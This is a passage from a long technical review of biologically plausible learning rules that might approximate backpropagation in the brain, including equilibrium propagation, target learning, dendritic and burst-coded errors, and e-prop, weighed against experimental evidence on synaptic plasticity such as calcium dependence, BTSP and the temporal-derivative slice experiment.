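Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026), in *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, applied the method to predictive coding, where the energy is half the sum of the squared errors. The small network then gives these states and estimates:

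| Nudge β | Hidden activity | Output | Estimated slope for w₁ | Estimated slope for w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (free state) | 0.5 | 1 | | |
| 0.01 | 0.519 | 1.048 | −1.90 | −0.49 |
| 0.1 | 0.633 | 1.333 | −1.33 | −0.42 |
| 1 | 0.833 | 1.833 | −0.33 | −0.14 |
| Backpropagation | 0.5 | 1 | −2 | −0.5 |

As β grows without limit, the hidden activity approaches 0.9 and the output approaches 2, which are the values predictive coding gives when the output is held at the target. For this network, then, the two methods are at opposite ends of the range of β. A predictive coding network also has no errors in its free state, so the second term of the formula is zero and the synapses don't need to store that state.

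Engineers can reduce the bias by nudging once towards the target and once away from it, then taking half the difference. With β = 0.01, this improves the estimate for w₁ from −1.90 to −2.005. Kerjan and colleagues say that comparing two nudged states is harder to justify in a brain.

Equilibrium propagation needs no separate backward circuit, because the same neurons perform the same computation in both phases. For networks that settle to a steady state, *Scaling Equilibrium Propagation to Deep ConvNets* cites a theorem that the small-nudge updates match, step by step, those of backpropagation through time, the version of backpropagation for signals that change over time. However, the input must stay constant while the network settles, and the usual models need two-way connections of equal strength.

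If brains use the small-nudge version, the target should shift neurons only slightly from the activity that the input alone produces. Feedback that changed their firing a lot would count against this version, and von Hünerbein and colleagues cite an analysis of recordings suggesting that targets do influence cortical neurons strongly during learning.

### The temporal-derivative rule and the pulvinar

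O'Reilly's temporal-derivative rule also compares two states, but takes them to be successive moments in ordinary brain activity. In the minus phase, the network predicts what will happen next. In the plus phase, the outcome arrives and spreads through the network's two-way connections. For a sending neuron with activity x and a receiving neuron with activity y, the weight changes by

dW = x⁺y⁺ − x⁻y⁻

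up to a step size. Suppose the sending neuron stays at 1 while the outcome raises the receiving neuron from 0.5 to 0.7. The weight then grows in proportion to 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. If both neurons stay equally active throughout, the weight doesn't change, however high their activity. Hebbian learning would have strengthened it.

Whittington and Bogacz pointed out that such a rule needs a signal marking the current phase, since co-activity must weaken the synapse in one phase and strengthen it in the other. O'Reilly proposes that the synapse can subtract a slow running average of its activity from a fast one. The fast average mostly reflects the outcome, while the slow one still contains much of the prediction, so their difference approximates the change from prediction to outcome without a separate phase signal.

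The alternation would come from the pulvinar, part of the thalamus, which lies deep in the brain and exchanges signals with the cortex. Pulvinar neurons get two kinds of input. Many synapses of ordinary strength come from higher cortical areas, and O'Reilly proposes that together they produce a prediction. A few exceptionally strong synapses, sometimes just one, come from layer 5 cells in lower areas. These cells fire in bursts every 100 to 200 milliseconds and are otherwise quiet, and each burst briefly makes the pulvinar represent the actual outcome. The pulvinar neurons send the prediction and then the outcome back to the cortex without computing the error themselves. A full cycle takes about 200 milliseconds.

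This makes the proposal easier to test than most. Pulvinar activity should look like a prediction before each burst and match the lower area's activity just after it. If cells there signalled the difference between the two, that would fit a different theory. Blocking the layer 5 bursts should stop the cortex from learning to predict. At single synapses, rising activity should cause LTP, falling activity should cause LTD, and steady activity should cause neither. *Synaptic Plasticity as a Function of the Temporal Derivative* set out to test this pattern.

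### Errors carried as activity differences

Lillicrap, Santoro and colleagues (2020), in *Backpropagation and the brain*, proposed that many of these rules are versions of one idea, which they called NGRAD (neural gradient representation by activity differences). In this scheme, feedback slightly changes neurons' activity, and that change serves as the error, so neurons never send a separate error signal.

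The appendix to the 2020 paper shows why this can work. Suppose a nudge moves the small network's output slightly towards its target, from 1 to 1.01. If the feedback strength equals w₂, the hidden neuron's activity moves by 2 × 0.01, from 0.5 to 0.52. The two changes, 0.01 and 0.02, are in the same ratio as backpropagation's errors, 1 and 2. With a curved activation function, a small extra input changes the neuron's output by that input times the slope of the curve, so the neuron's response already includes the factor φ′. Each weight then changes in proportion to the sending neuron's activity times the change in the receiving neuron's activity. The argument assumes that the feedback weights match the forward weights and that, without a nudge, the feedback would exactly reproduce the activity from the forward pass.

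*Activation Relaxation* (2020) describes the grouping broadly enough to include differences between separate populations of neurons as well as differences over time. That description covers equilibrium propagation, the temporal-derivative rule, predictive coding and several dendritic models. It excludes the original form of feedback alignment, because that method sends the errors themselves.

The rules in this group avoid the objection that spikes cannot carry signed errors, because the difference between two states of activity can be negative even when the activity in both is positive. They may also explain why synaptic change depends on the order of spikes. Lillicrap and colleagues note that a synapse would look exactly like one that follows spike-timing-dependent plasticity if it compared the receiving neuron's firing rate just after a presynaptic spike with its rate just before. But evidence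 that synapses respond to a change in activity supports every rule in the group that uses differences over time, so it can't show whether a brain uses any particular one.

### Target learning

In target learning, feedback pushes a neuron towards a desired activity, and its synapses change until the push is no longer necessary. Urbanczik and Senn's 2014 model, which von Hünerbein and colleagues take as their starting point, does this in a single cell. Ordinary inputs arrive on a dendrite, whose voltage amounts to a prediction of what the soma will do. Other synapses, fixed in strength, pull the soma towards the target. The ordinary inputs change by

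Δw ∝ [φ(u) − φ(v*)] × (activity of the sending neuron)

where u is the soma's voltage and v* is the voltage the soma would have if the dendrite alone drove it. When the two agree, learning stops, and the neuron behaves correctly with or without its teacher.

Classical target propagation sets targets for hidden neurons by passing the desired output backwards through an approximate inverse of the forward connections. In the small network, the output should be 2 and w₂ is 2, so the hidden neuron's target is 1 and the push is 0.5. Target propagation divides the output error by w₂, whereas backpropagation multiplies the error by w₂. A neuron with a strong influence on the output therefore gets a small push from target propagation but a large error from backpropagation.

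Deep feedback control, another member of the family, sends the output error directly to every layer and keeps adjusting this feedback until the output reaches its target. This approximates Gauss–Newton optimisation, which uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. It works with a range of feedback connections that don't mirror the forward ones, so it avoids much of the weight transport problem. A third model, ELiSE, learns sequences. During development, it forms a sparse, fixed set of connections that carry targets, with delays, from the output neurons to the hidden ones.

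These rules also don't require feedback to leave a neuron's activity unchanged. Max and colleagues list that requirement among the implausible features of artificial networks, because learning signals strongly affect firing in living animals. In their own circuit, feedback's push on activity can be adjusted from backpropagation-like to target-like. Von Hünerbein and colleagues cite critics who find it unclear how a neuron would compute the difference between two of its compartments and deliver the result to the right synapse.

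If this family of alternatives is right, activity in the soma and the dendrite should converge as an animal learns, and removing the teaching input should have less and less effect. Some suggestive evidence comes from the hippocampus, where blocking the mossy fibres, a strong input to region CA3, impairs spatial learning but not later recall. We would expect this if the fibres carried targets. But an input that enables plasticity without specifying a target could produce the same result.

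### Errors in dendrites and in bursts

Dendritic error models put the error in the apical dendrite of the neuron that has to learn. This dispenses with separate error neurons and uses the fact that feedback already arrives there. Feedback from the next area excites the dendrite, and local inhibitory cells, called interneurons, learn to cancel the part of it that the current input makes predictable:

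error in the dendrite = feedback from the next area − inhibition from local interneurons

In the small network with feedback strength 2, an output of 1 produces feedback of 2, and a trained interneuron subtracts 2. If a teacher then nudges the output to 1.1, the feedback rises to 2.2 while the inhibition stays at 2. The remaining 0.2 in the dendrite equals the nudge of 0.1 multiplied by w₂. The forward synapses then follow the delta rule, using this remainder as the teaching signal.

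Galloni, Peddada and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning*, built a version with separate excitatory and inhibitory cells, so that it obeys Dale's law. An interneuron's synapse onto the dendrite changes by −η × d × a, where d is the state of the dendrite and a is the interneuron's activity. This drives d towards zero while no teacher is present. Once a teacher acts, a forward synapse changes by η × d × φ′ × (activity of the sending neuron). The model is called dendritic target propagation, but von Hünerbein and colleagues show that its updates are algebraically the same as those of an earlier model named after backpropagation. Galloni and colleagues first set the feedback weights equal to the forward ones and later let them learn separately.

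Galloni and colleagues also tried leaving some of the inhibitory connections fixed and random instead of training them. This did no harm for interneurons that act on the soma. But fixing the input connections to interneurons that act on the dendrite disrupted the cancellation, and the network classified images poorly. The model therefore predicts that a brain needs plasticity more in the interneurons that act on the dendrite than in those that act on the soma.

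These models predict that interneuron activity should match feedback from the next area when nothing is unexpected, and that a difference between the two should appear in the dendrites when something is unexpected. The match has to be close, at least on average across a population, which von Hünerbein and colleagues think is hard to reconcile with the uneven way interneurons combine their inputs. They also say it is unclear whether the scheme can carry useful errors across more than two areas.

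Once an error sits in the dendrite, the neuron still has to pass it on through the same axon that carries its activity. Burstprop, introduced by Payeur and colleagues in 2021, uses the fact that pyramidal cells fire both single spikes and rapid bursts. The input to the soma sets how often the cell produces an event of either kind. The apical dendrite sets the probability that an event will be a burst. Forward synapses that tire quickly respond to a burst much as they do to a single spike, so the next area receives the activity. Feedback synapses that strengthen with rapid repetition respond mainly to bursts, so the previous area receives the error. A synapse changes by

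Δw ∝ (B − P × S) × E

where B is the number of bursts, S the number of events, P the usual fraction of bursts, and E a running average of the sending neuron's activity. Suppose a neuron produces 10 events and normally turns a fifth of them into bursts. Three bursts are one more than expected and strengthen its active inputs, while one burst weakens them.

Burstprop removes the objection that a neuron has a single output channel. The original version needs a separate phase to establish the baseline burst fraction, because feedback produces some bursts even without an error. A later version cancels the baseline with an extra feedback connection. Another uses long and short bursts for positive and negative errors, though there is little evidence that real neurons do this. Evidence for Burstprop in a brain would include a burst fraction that follows errors while the overall event rate follows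 the stimulus, and individual synapses that strengthen after bursts (LTP) but weaken after single spikes (LTD).

### Learning by trial and error

All the rules so far need feedback that reaches individual neurons or synapses. Reward-modulated perturbation needs only a scalar teaching signal. Each neuron's activity fluctuates at random, and if the result turns out better than expected, its synapses change so as to repeat the fluctuation:

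Δw = η × (improvement in the result) × (the neuron's own fluctuation) × (activity of the sending neuron)

Suppose the hidden neuron in the small network fires at 0.6 instead of 0.5 because of a random fluctuation. The output becomes 1.2 and the loss falls from 0.5 to 0.32. Dividing the improvement of 0.18 by the fluctuation of 0.1 gives 1.8, close to backpropagation's 2. This calculation doesn't require information about w₂, so the rule needs neither weight transport nor a backward path.

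Learning from a scalar signal slows as networks grow. *Scaling Forward Gradient With Local Losses* (2022) points out that perturbing activities instead of weights helps. A thousand neurons with a thousand inputs each have a million weights but only a thousand activities. Without the fluctuation term, a global reward can't separate useful synapses from idle ones. *Controlling the Humanoid Robot H1-2 With a Simulated Biologically Plausible Network* (2026) describes this failure in a robot controller, where a synapse that led to the correct joint position received the same reward as one that contributed almost nothing.

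A brain that learned by trial and error would need a source of variability, and silencing that source should stop learning without harming skills already acquired. In songbirds, a plausible source is a brain nucleus called LMAN, which varies the activity of the area that drives song. The neuron-specific signals that Francioni and colleagues found in mice don't rule out trial and error as one part of learning.

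Forward-forward, which Hinton proposed in 2022, replaces the backward pass with a second forward pass. The network runs once on real data and once on deliberately false data, such as an image with the wrong label. Learning raises each layer's total activity on the real example and lowers it on the false one, by changing weights in proportion to ±(receiving activity) × (sending activity), with plus for real data and minus for false. Each layer learns without any signal from the layers above it, so an early layer can't adjust to make a later one work better. Hinton suggested that the false examples might come during sleep. It would count in favour of the idea if a synapse strengthened when its two neurons were active together during waking, and weakened when they were active together during sleep.

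### Credit over time

Speech and movement pose a harder problem because the activity that caused an error may have ended long before the error appears. Engineers use backpropagation through time, which treats each moment as another layer. A neuron's error at time t depends on the errors at time t + 1, so the calculation must start at the end of the sequence and work backwards through a record of the network's activity. Lillicrap and colleagues defended the idea that the cortex could approximate backpropagation, but found it "much harder to see" how it could implement this version.

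The calculation can run forwards instead, if each synapse keeps a record of its influence on every neuron in the network. For a thousand fully connected neurons, that means about a billion stored numbers, most of them about distant cells. E-prop keeps only the part of the record that is local to the synapse, called an eligibility trace. The weight changes by

Δw = η × Σₜ (learning signal at the receiving neuron at time t) × (eligibility trace at time t)

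In a simple neuron that retains nine tenths of its voltage from one step to the next, an input of 1 leaves a trace of 1, then 0.9, then 0.81. If the error arrives five steps later, the synapse still gets 0.59 of the credit. This requires no recording or backward replay. E-prop leaves out the influence a neuron has on its own future through other neurons, so it can miss the cause of an error that reached the output by a long, indirect route.

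E-prop needs a synaptic trace, called an eligibility trace, that outlasts the activity that produced it, and a learning signal that arrives before the trace fades. As evidence for such a signal, *Biologically inspired alternatives to backpropagation through time* (2019) cites the error-related negativity, a fast brain response to mistakes that appears even before sensory feedback about the mistake arrives. This response shows that the brain can produce an error signal early enough, but not that the signal differs from neuron to neuron. Von Hünerbein and colleagues object that eligibility traces of this kind are incompatible with the delays in signals between neurons.

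Ellenberger, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Backpropagation through space, time and the brain*, which *Nature Communications* published in 2026, take another approach, in which neurons estimate future errors from how present ones are changing. They call it Generalized Latent Equilibrium. A neuron's membrane smooths its input over a few tens of milliseconds, so its voltage lags behind. But neurons can also respond to how fast their voltage is changing, which makes their output run ahead:

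output = φ(u + τ × du/dt)

where u is the voltage and τ sets how far ahead the neuron looks. In the model, each representation neuron that lags has an error neuron that runs ahead by a matching amount. The error then lines up in time with the activity that caused it, and the synapse can follow the ordinary delta rule at every moment.

Exact backpropagation through time would use an average over future errors, which no cell can have. Ellenberger and colleagues show that the extrapolation they use instead shifts every frequency component of the error signal by the correct amount of time but gets its size wrong. If an error neuron compensates for a lag with time constant τ and there is no other filtering, a component of angular frequency ω is too large by a factor of 1 + (ωτ)². When τ is 20 milliseconds, an error that oscillates twice a second is about 6 percent too large, and one that oscillates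 eight times a second is about twice as large as it should be. The sign stays correct, and fast components tend to average out. In a test with a chain of two slow neurons, the rule learned to copy a target signal, while backpropagation with instantaneous errors failed because its errors fell out of sync with the activity.

The circuit still needs backward connections that mirror the forward ones. *A Variational Latent Equilibrium for Learning in Neuronal Circuits* (Brandt, Haider and colleagues, 2026) modifies the theory so that the backward weights can also learn to correct the errors' size.

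Experiments had already found neurons whose output runs ahead of their input, which supports one part of the theory. The pairing of cells with opposite shifts is still a prediction. According to EBRAINS's *From brains to AI*, the Bern team is now searching brain data for signs of its models. If the model is right about which layers hold its two streams, a slow representation neuron in layer 5 or 6 should be paired with error neurons in layers 2 and 3, and their activity should run ahead by about as much as the representation neuron's activity lags. If the error neurons lagged too, their errors would reach the synapse too late.

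## What is known about how synapses change?

Each of these learning rules implies that certain events will strengthen a synapse and others will weaken it. Experimenters can test this by stimulating a neuron's inputs and measuring how strongly it responds before and after. Most have used slices, which are thin sections of brain that stay alive in a dish for some hours. Slices let an experimenter control both sides of a synapse, but they lack the animal's senses and behaviour and most of its feedback connections. Neuroscientists therefore know a good deal about how synapses can change, but much less about which changes happen while an animal learns.

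### Calcium and the direction of change

At most excitatory synapses in the cortex and hippocampus, a lasting change begins when calcium flows into the receiving cell. Much of it enters through the NMDA receptor, a channel that opens properly only if the sending neuron releases its transmitter while the receiving cell is already electrically excited. The receptor thus detects roughly the joint activity that Hebb's rule requires. Inglebert and Debanne (2021), in *Calcium and Spike Timing-Dependent Plasticity*, review the evidence that this inflow matters. Blocking the receptor prevents LTP, and a chemical that binds calcium inside the cell prevents both LTP and LTD.

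According to the calcium control hypothesis, the amount of calcium determines whether a synapse strengthens or weakens. Below a lower threshold the synapse doesn't change, between the two thresholds it weakens (LTD), and above the upper one it strengthens (LTP). Releasing calcium artificially inside CA1 neurons produces LTP or LTD depending on the amount. But the hypothesis has exceptions. Inglebert and Debanne note that in layers 2 and 3 of the cortex, the same rise in calcium can lead to either LTP or LTD.

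Even where the hypothesis holds, it leaves the learning rule open. Moldwin, Azran and Segev (2025), in *The calcitron*, built a simple model neuron with four sources of calcium: the synapse's own input, activity at other synapses, the cell's own spikes, and a supervisor, such as strong input to the apical dendrite. Changing how much calcium each source contributes changes the rule. Suppose the thresholds are 1 and 1.5, in arbitrary units, and calcium comes only from the synapse's input and the cell's spikes:

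| Calcium from input | Calcium from spike | Input alone | Spike alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | no change | no change | LTP (1.6) |
| 1.2 | 0.8 | LTD | no change | LTP (2.0) |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | no change | no change | LTD (1.2) |

When the calcium from each source is 0.8, the neuron follows Hebb's rule, but when it is 0.6, the neuron follows the opposite rule, and neurons that fire together lose their connection. By adding a supervisor, Moldwin and colleagues could make the same neuron learn from a teacher, or store a pattern after a single example. Knowing that calcium controls a synapse therefore doesn't tell us what the synapse learns unless we also know what controls the calcium.

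### Why the textbook timing curve fails

The textbook form of spike-timing-dependent plasticity fits this picture. A presynaptic spike just before a postsynaptic one lets in a lot of calcium, and the reverse order lets in less. But most of the experiments supporting this timing rule bathed the tissue in 2 to 3 millimolar calcium, whereas the fluid around neurons in a young rodent's brain contains about 1.3 to 1.8.

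Inglebert and Debanne describe experiments that repeated the standard procedure on the synapses between hippocampal areas CA3 and CA1, pairing single spikes about once every three seconds at different calcium concentrations. At 3 millimolar, the textbook curve appeared. At 1.8 millimolar, the synapse weakened whichever cell fired first, and at 1.3 it did not change. The curve returned when the experimenters paired the spikes five to ten times a second, or made the receiving cell fire three or four spikes each time instead of one.

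*A calcium-based plasticity model for predicting long-term potentiation and depression* could cite no experiment in the neocortex at natural calcium levels, so it simulated one. In the simulation, lowering the calcium to 1.2 millimolar made synaptic changes smaller and restricted them to faster activity, with long-term potentiation appearing only at 30 spikes a second and above.

There is little evidence from living animals, and most of it comes from animals under anaesthetic. When experimenters paired whisker movements with spikes in the touch cortex of adult rats, LTD was fairly common but faded within five to ten minutes, and LTP was rare. Chemicals that accompany reward and arousal can also affect how synapses change. Dopamine, for example, can turn LTD into LTP at the synapses from CA3 to CA1, so identical spikes may have opposite effects depending on the animal's state.

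Neurons in a working brain also fire irregularly, in patterns that neither kind of slice procedure reproduces exactly. *Synaptic Plasticity Is Predicted by Spatiotemporal Firing Rate Patterns* describes a model in which plasticity under such variable activity doesn't depend on precise spike timing. The timing curve looks like one result of a more general process under particular conditions, so a learning rule gains little support from reproducing it.

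### One event and a window of seconds

Windows of 20 milliseconds are also too short for much behaviour. An animal that finds water may need to change synapses that were active several seconds earlier. Behavioural-timescale synaptic plasticity, or BTSP, can do this. Researchers know it best from place cells, neurons in CA1 that fire when the animal is in a particular spot, called the cell's place field.

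The trigger for BTSP is a plateau potential, a long electrical event in the dendrites that depends on input from the entorhinal cortex, a neighbouring area. A single plateau can change synapses that were active within several seconds of it. *Entorhinal cortex directs learning-related changes in CA1 representations* reports that silent CA1 neurons acquired place fields in a single lap of the track. On average this happened after about 23 laps, and the neuron had been active at that spot on only about one of them. The new field begins before the spot where the plateau occurred, so the cell starts firing before the animal gets there. The field is also wider if the animal was running faster, because it covered more ground in the same few seconds.

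Plateaus can also weaken synapses. *Bidirectional synaptic plasticity rapidly modifies hippocampal representations* reports that they strengthen weak inputs and weaken strong ones, which lets an existing place field move. According to *A simple model for Behavioral Time Scale Synaptic Plasticity (BTSP)*, the change depends on when an input arrives relative to the entorhinal signal, not on the relative timing of the two neurons' spikes.

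A CA1 neuron thus receives an instructive signal separate from its ordinary inputs and output, which Hebbian learning lacks. It is less clear whether the signal carries an error. *A simple model* treats its arrival as roughly random, in which case it would recruit cells to store whatever is happening. But entorhinal input can encode cues that predict reward, which may explain why so many CA1 neurons come to represent rewarded places.

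Nobody knows how widespread BTSP is. It can produce responses to odours as well as places. *Rapid formation of non-spatial hippocampal representations consistent with behavioral timescale synaptic plasticity* describes CA1 neurons that began responding to odours after the experimenters used light to trigger plateau-like events in them. However, *Distinct types of dendritic Ca2+ spikes in CA3 pyramidal neurons* reports that in the neighbouring area CA3, 60 of 63 plateaus left a neuron's activity essentially unchanged. Two studies from 2025, one from Harnett's laboratory, describe a similar mechanism in layer 5 of the neocortex. *The grand challenge in cellular neurophysiology* still lists as open questions whether BTSP operates beyond CA1 and when it outweighs Hebbian change.

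### Two rules in one neuron

William Wright, Nathan Hedrick and Takaki Komiyama watched individual synapses in the neocortex as mice learned, over two weeks, to press a lever at a tone to get water. They published the results in *Science* in April 2025, and Dolan (2025) describes the study in detail in *Different parts of the same neuron learn in different ways, study finds*. The team imaged pyramidal neurons in layers 2 and 3 of the motor cortex, using one sensor for the transmitter arriving at each synapse and another for calcium in the receiving cell. This let them compare each synapse's input with the neuron's activity and see which synapses later grew.

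Synapses on the basal dendrites grew stronger if they had been active when the neuron fired, as Hebb's rule predicts. On the apical dendrites, synapses grew stronger if they had been active together with their neighbours on the same branch. When the team prevented some of the neurons from firing, the basal synapses on those neurons no longer strengthened, but the apical ones still did. UC San Diego's *Groundbreaking Study Uncovers How Our Brain Learns* says the researchers were surprised to find several rules at work in one cell.

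The study covers one cell type in one area, but it causes difficulties for some proposed alternatives to backpropagation. Plain feedback alignment keeps feedback synapses fixed, but Wright and colleagues saw synapses change on the apical dendrite, where much of the feedback to a pyramidal neuron arrives. Schemes with learned feedback let these synapses change, but usually in a way that depends on the receiving neuron's own activity, which doesn't fit with apical synapses strengthening in a silenced neuron. This counts only mildly against those rules, however, because apical dendrites also receive other inputs and the imaging didn't separate the feedback synapses from the rest.

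The basal result is harder to interpret. A synapse that strengthens when its neuron fires could be following Hebb's rule alone, or it could be following a target-learning rule if feedback made the neuron fire at the right moments. Distinguishing between the two would require knowing why the neuron fired.

### Rising and falling activity

*Synaptic Plasticity as a Function of the Temporal Derivative* (Jang et al., June 2026) directly tests the temporal-derivative rule, under which a synapse should respond to changes in activity but not to the level of activity. O'Reilly, the rule's main proponent, is one of the paper's four authors.

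The team used hippocampal slices from mice 16 to 18 days old. They removed area CA3, stimulated the axons that had come from it, and recorded from one CA1 neuron per slice. The first half of each 200-millisecond trial stood for a prediction and the second half for an outcome. In each half, the axons received only two or three pulses (at 25 per second) or about five (at 50 per second), while a matching weak or strong current excited the CA1 neuron. The team repeated the chosen pattern ten times with short pauses, then tracked the synapses' strength for up to 45 minutes.

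| Pattern | Strength after 30–35 minutes (baseline 1, ± standard error) | Cells | Rule predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising, 25 to 50 | 1.42 ± 0.15 | 12 | LTP |
| Falling, 50 to 25 | 0.73 ± 0.10 | 18 | LTD |
| Steady 25 | 1.12 ± 0.15 | 12 | no change |
| Steady 50 | 1.09 ± 0.08 | 11 | no change |

The difference between rising and falling activity is the firmest result. The two patterns contain the same number of pulses in a different order, yet their averages differ by 0.69, nearly four times the standard error of that difference. A rule that responds only to the total amount of activity can't explain this. Under such a rule, steady activity at 50 should produce the most LTP, but the team found no net change there. That finding is less secure. The averages for rising activity and steady activity at 50 differ by 0.33, about 1.9 times the standard error, so a modest effect of steady activity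 could have gone undetected.

The experiment also changed the activity of both neurons together. In a network that learns by this rule, the important case is often one in which feedback changes only the receiving neuron, perhaps slightly. Jang and colleagues leave open how the timing of the two neurons' activity affects the result. They also found that the CA1 neurons often fired fewer spikes than intended, but they kept the currents fixed, reasoning that the synapse responds more to the cell's overall excitation than to its spikes.

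The bath contained 2 millimolar calcium, somewhat above the natural level. Someone should repeat the experiment at 1.3 millimolar, because the timing curve depends so much on calcium. The fast, repeated stimulation makes the effect more likely to persist at that level, since stronger stimulation of this kind restored the timing curve.

Jang and colleagues call their results "critical empirical support" for the hypothesis that the neocortex learns by backpropagation, but they used hippocampal tissue from young animals. They argue that the same mechanism operates in CA1 and the neocortex, alongside BTSP for rapid learning, although this experiment can't confirm that. No error travelled through a network either, because an electrode supplied the "outcome" directly to the cell. The experiment supports one necessary part of O'Reilly's theory, and ordinary Hebbian learning would not have predicted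 the result. The larger claim, that changes in activity carry the right errors to the right neurons, remains untested.

### The target-learning reading

A group in Zurich started from a different synaptic rule and reached the opposite conclusion about the cortex. De Haan, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2025), in *Target learning rather than backpropagation explains learning in the mammalian neocortex*, adopted a calcium rule that Graupner and Brunel proposed in 2012. *Plastic Arbor* gives the equation, whose main part is

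τ × dw/dt = γₚ(1 − w) × [c > θₚ] − γ_d w × [c > θ_d]

Here w is the synapse's strength, between 0 and 1, c is the calcium concentration, and θₚ and θ_d are the upper and lower thresholds. Each square bracket equals 1 while its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The two γ terms set how fast the synapse strengthens and weakens, and τ sets the overall pace. The full equation adds random noise and a term that pulls an undisturbed synapse towards either a weak or a strong state.

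The group put this synapse into a model of a pyramidal neuron with an apical dendrite. In the model, apical input keeps the cell excited for longer and so guides change at the basal synapses, but it also makes the cell fire more. *Biological evidence that the cortex does not implement backpropagation* (de Haan, 2024) reports that recordings from layer 5 neurons in slices of mouse prefrontal cortex confirmed this. The increase in firing fits target learning better than it fits versions of backpropagation in which feedback barely changes a neuron's activity.

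The group then compared both kinds of learning with activity in living mice. *Credit Assignment in Cortex* (Beumer, 2025), a master's thesis from the same group, describes this comparison most fully. Five mice saw one of two images for two seconds, then a grey screen for 58 seconds, while a microscope recorded thousands of neurons in their visual cortex. During the grey periods, groups of neurons sometimes became active together in what the original experimenters classified as reactivations of an image. Beumer treated the response to an image as ordinary processing and the reactivation as learning. If the cortex used backpropagation, the two should look alike. But a reactivation resembled the response to its own image less than the responses to the two images resembled each other.

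The argument depends on the cortex learning during reactivations. As evidence, Beumer tried to predict whether a neuron would respond more or less strongly the next time an image appeared. Predictions based on the neuron's last two responses were 66 percent accurate, and those based on its last response and the reactivation were 75 percent accurate. But a neuron that learned nothing and varied at random around a fixed level could produce similar figures. Across three random numbers in a row, the direction of change reverses two times in three, so always predicting a reversal would be right that often. Someone who knew the neuron's typical level could predict a fall after any response above it and a rise after any response below it, and would be right three times in four. Random variation doesn't explain everything, since predictions based on reactivations alone were 61 percent accurate, but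 it makes the higher accuracy weak evidence that the cortex learns anything from reactivations.

Beumer acknowledges other weaknesses. The mice had no task and received no reward, so the changes could just be habituation. The recordings came from layers 2 and 3, while most of the theories concern layer 5. The classifier also found "reactivations" of images before the mice had ever seen them, and Beumer couldn't reliably tell which image a reactivation belonged to. The slice experiments on apical input seem to me the stronger part of the group's case. They show that feedback can both guide plasticity and raise a neuron's firing rate, which is hard to reconcile with rules that need feedback to have only a very weak effect on activity, but they don't rule out every version of backpropagation.

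### What would separate the two readings

The two groups' synaptic rules conflict. Under the calcium rule, steady high activity should keep calcium above the upper threshold for at least as long as rising activity does, so the rule does not obviously explain why LTP occurs only when activity rises. It may lack a slower process that compares recent activity with earlier activity. Alternatively, calcium in the CA1 neurons may not have followed the intended pattern; Jang and colleagues recorded voltages, not calcium. Measuring calcium at cortical synapses during the same four patterns would help settle this.

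But even a clear answer might not let us decide between backpropagation and target learning. If feedback pushes a neuron towards a target, its activity changes from what its inputs produced to what the target requires. A synapse sensitive to change could learn from that as well as from a prediction followed by an outcome. The Zurich group itself has used such synapses in *Learning cortical hierarchies with temporal Hebbian updates* (Vilimelis Aceituno, Tristany Farinha and colleagues, 2023), which connects learning from changes in activity with target propagation. The results from CA1 therefore fit both backpropagation and target learning.

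Beumer's test has the same problem in reverse. A large difference between the first response and the learning state would be evidence against equilibrium propagation with small nudges. It would be little evidence against O'Reilly's theory, because the prediction and the outcome can also differ a lot in that theory.

A better test would measure the feedback each neuron receives, because neurons that strongly influence the output get large errors from backpropagation but only small pushes from classical target propagation. Experimenters could set that influence themselves by letting an animal control a device with chosen neurons. Another test would check which synapses change. In standard backpropagation, a synapse changes only if its sending neuron was active during the original response. In target learning, a synapse can also change if its sending neuron becomes active only once the target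 arrives. O'Reilly's formula also allows this, so the test would distinguish target learning and O'Reilly's formula from standard backpropagation but not from each other.

Researchers would have to run any such experiment early in training, while the animal still makes large mistakes. Beumer notes that the two methods' updates converge as a network approaches good performance, because the gap between actual and desired activity shrinks.

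### Circuits with an identified teaching signal

Researchers have a much better idea of what provides the teaching signal in the cerebellum, which helps to make movements accurate. Its large output neurons, called Purkinje cells, each receive a great many weak inputs from parallel fibres, which carry information about the current situation, and a single very powerful input from a climbing fibre. In the classic theory, the climbing fibre fires when a movement goes wrong. The parallel-fibre synapses that were active around that time then weaken, so the cell responds differently when the same situation recurs.

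Moldwin and colleagues treat the climbing fibre as a supervisor that adds calcium. They note that the two calcium thresholds seem to be reversed in Purkinje cells, where a medium amount strengthens a synapse and a large amount weakens it. A burst of calcium that would cause LTP in the cortex would therefore cause LTD in the cerebellum, and a cortical rule applied there would predict the wrong direction of change.

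The fruit fly's mushroom body, a centre for learning about smells, has a similar arrangement. Around 2,000 neurons called Kenyon cells represent odours, and each odour activates only a few of them. They connect to a small number of output neurons that push the fly towards an odour or away from it. Dopamine neurons divide these connections into compartments, and different dopamine neurons respond to punishment and reward. If an electric shock follows an odour, dopamine weakens the synapses from the active Kenyon cells onto output neurons that promote approach, and the fly then avoids the odour. Activating the right dopamine neurons in place of the shock can also teach the fly to avoid the odour.

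Researchers still argue about what climbing fibres and dopamine neurons signal besides errors and punishments. But in both circuits they can identify the fibre that carries the teaching signal, stimulate it and see which synapses change. These synapses are directly on the neurons that receive the teaching signal, close to the circuit's output. The fly doesn't have to send an error back through several layers of Kenyon cells, so it avoids the hardest part of the problem that backpropagation solves.

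A cortical neuron has no known equivalent of the climbing fibre. Its apical dendrite receives feedback from many areas, and this feedback may convey attention, context or expectation as well as any error. The entorhinal input to CA1 comes closest to an identified teaching signal in the studies above, but CA1 is part of the hippocampus, whose circuits differ from those of the neocortex.

### From a synapse's rule to a network's algorithm

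A synapse responds to what happens at its two ends, whatever the cause. If the synapses in the two-weight network followed the temporal-derivative rule exactly, they would pass Jang and colleagues' test whether the feedback connection had the right sign or the wrong one. But the network would approximate backpropagation only if the sign were right.

Activity also changes for reasons unrelated to errors. Many cortical neurons fire strongly when a stimulus appears and then fire less, even if the stimulus stays the same. If a synapse weakened whenever activity fell, it would weaken each time this happened, unless some other process compensated. Whether the rule helps an animal learn depends on how much of the change in activity comes from errors, which experiments on brain slices can't show.

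The same kind of plasticity can also serve different purposes in different circuits. According to the review *Long-term potentiation*, LTP at the synapses from CA3 to CA1 appears to support memory for events without a teaching signal, while LTP at one set of synapses elsewhere in the hippocampus may support learning from reward. Jang and colleagues, however, found support for learning from errors at the synapses from CA3 to CA1. Both accounts may be right if those synapses support more than one kind of learning.

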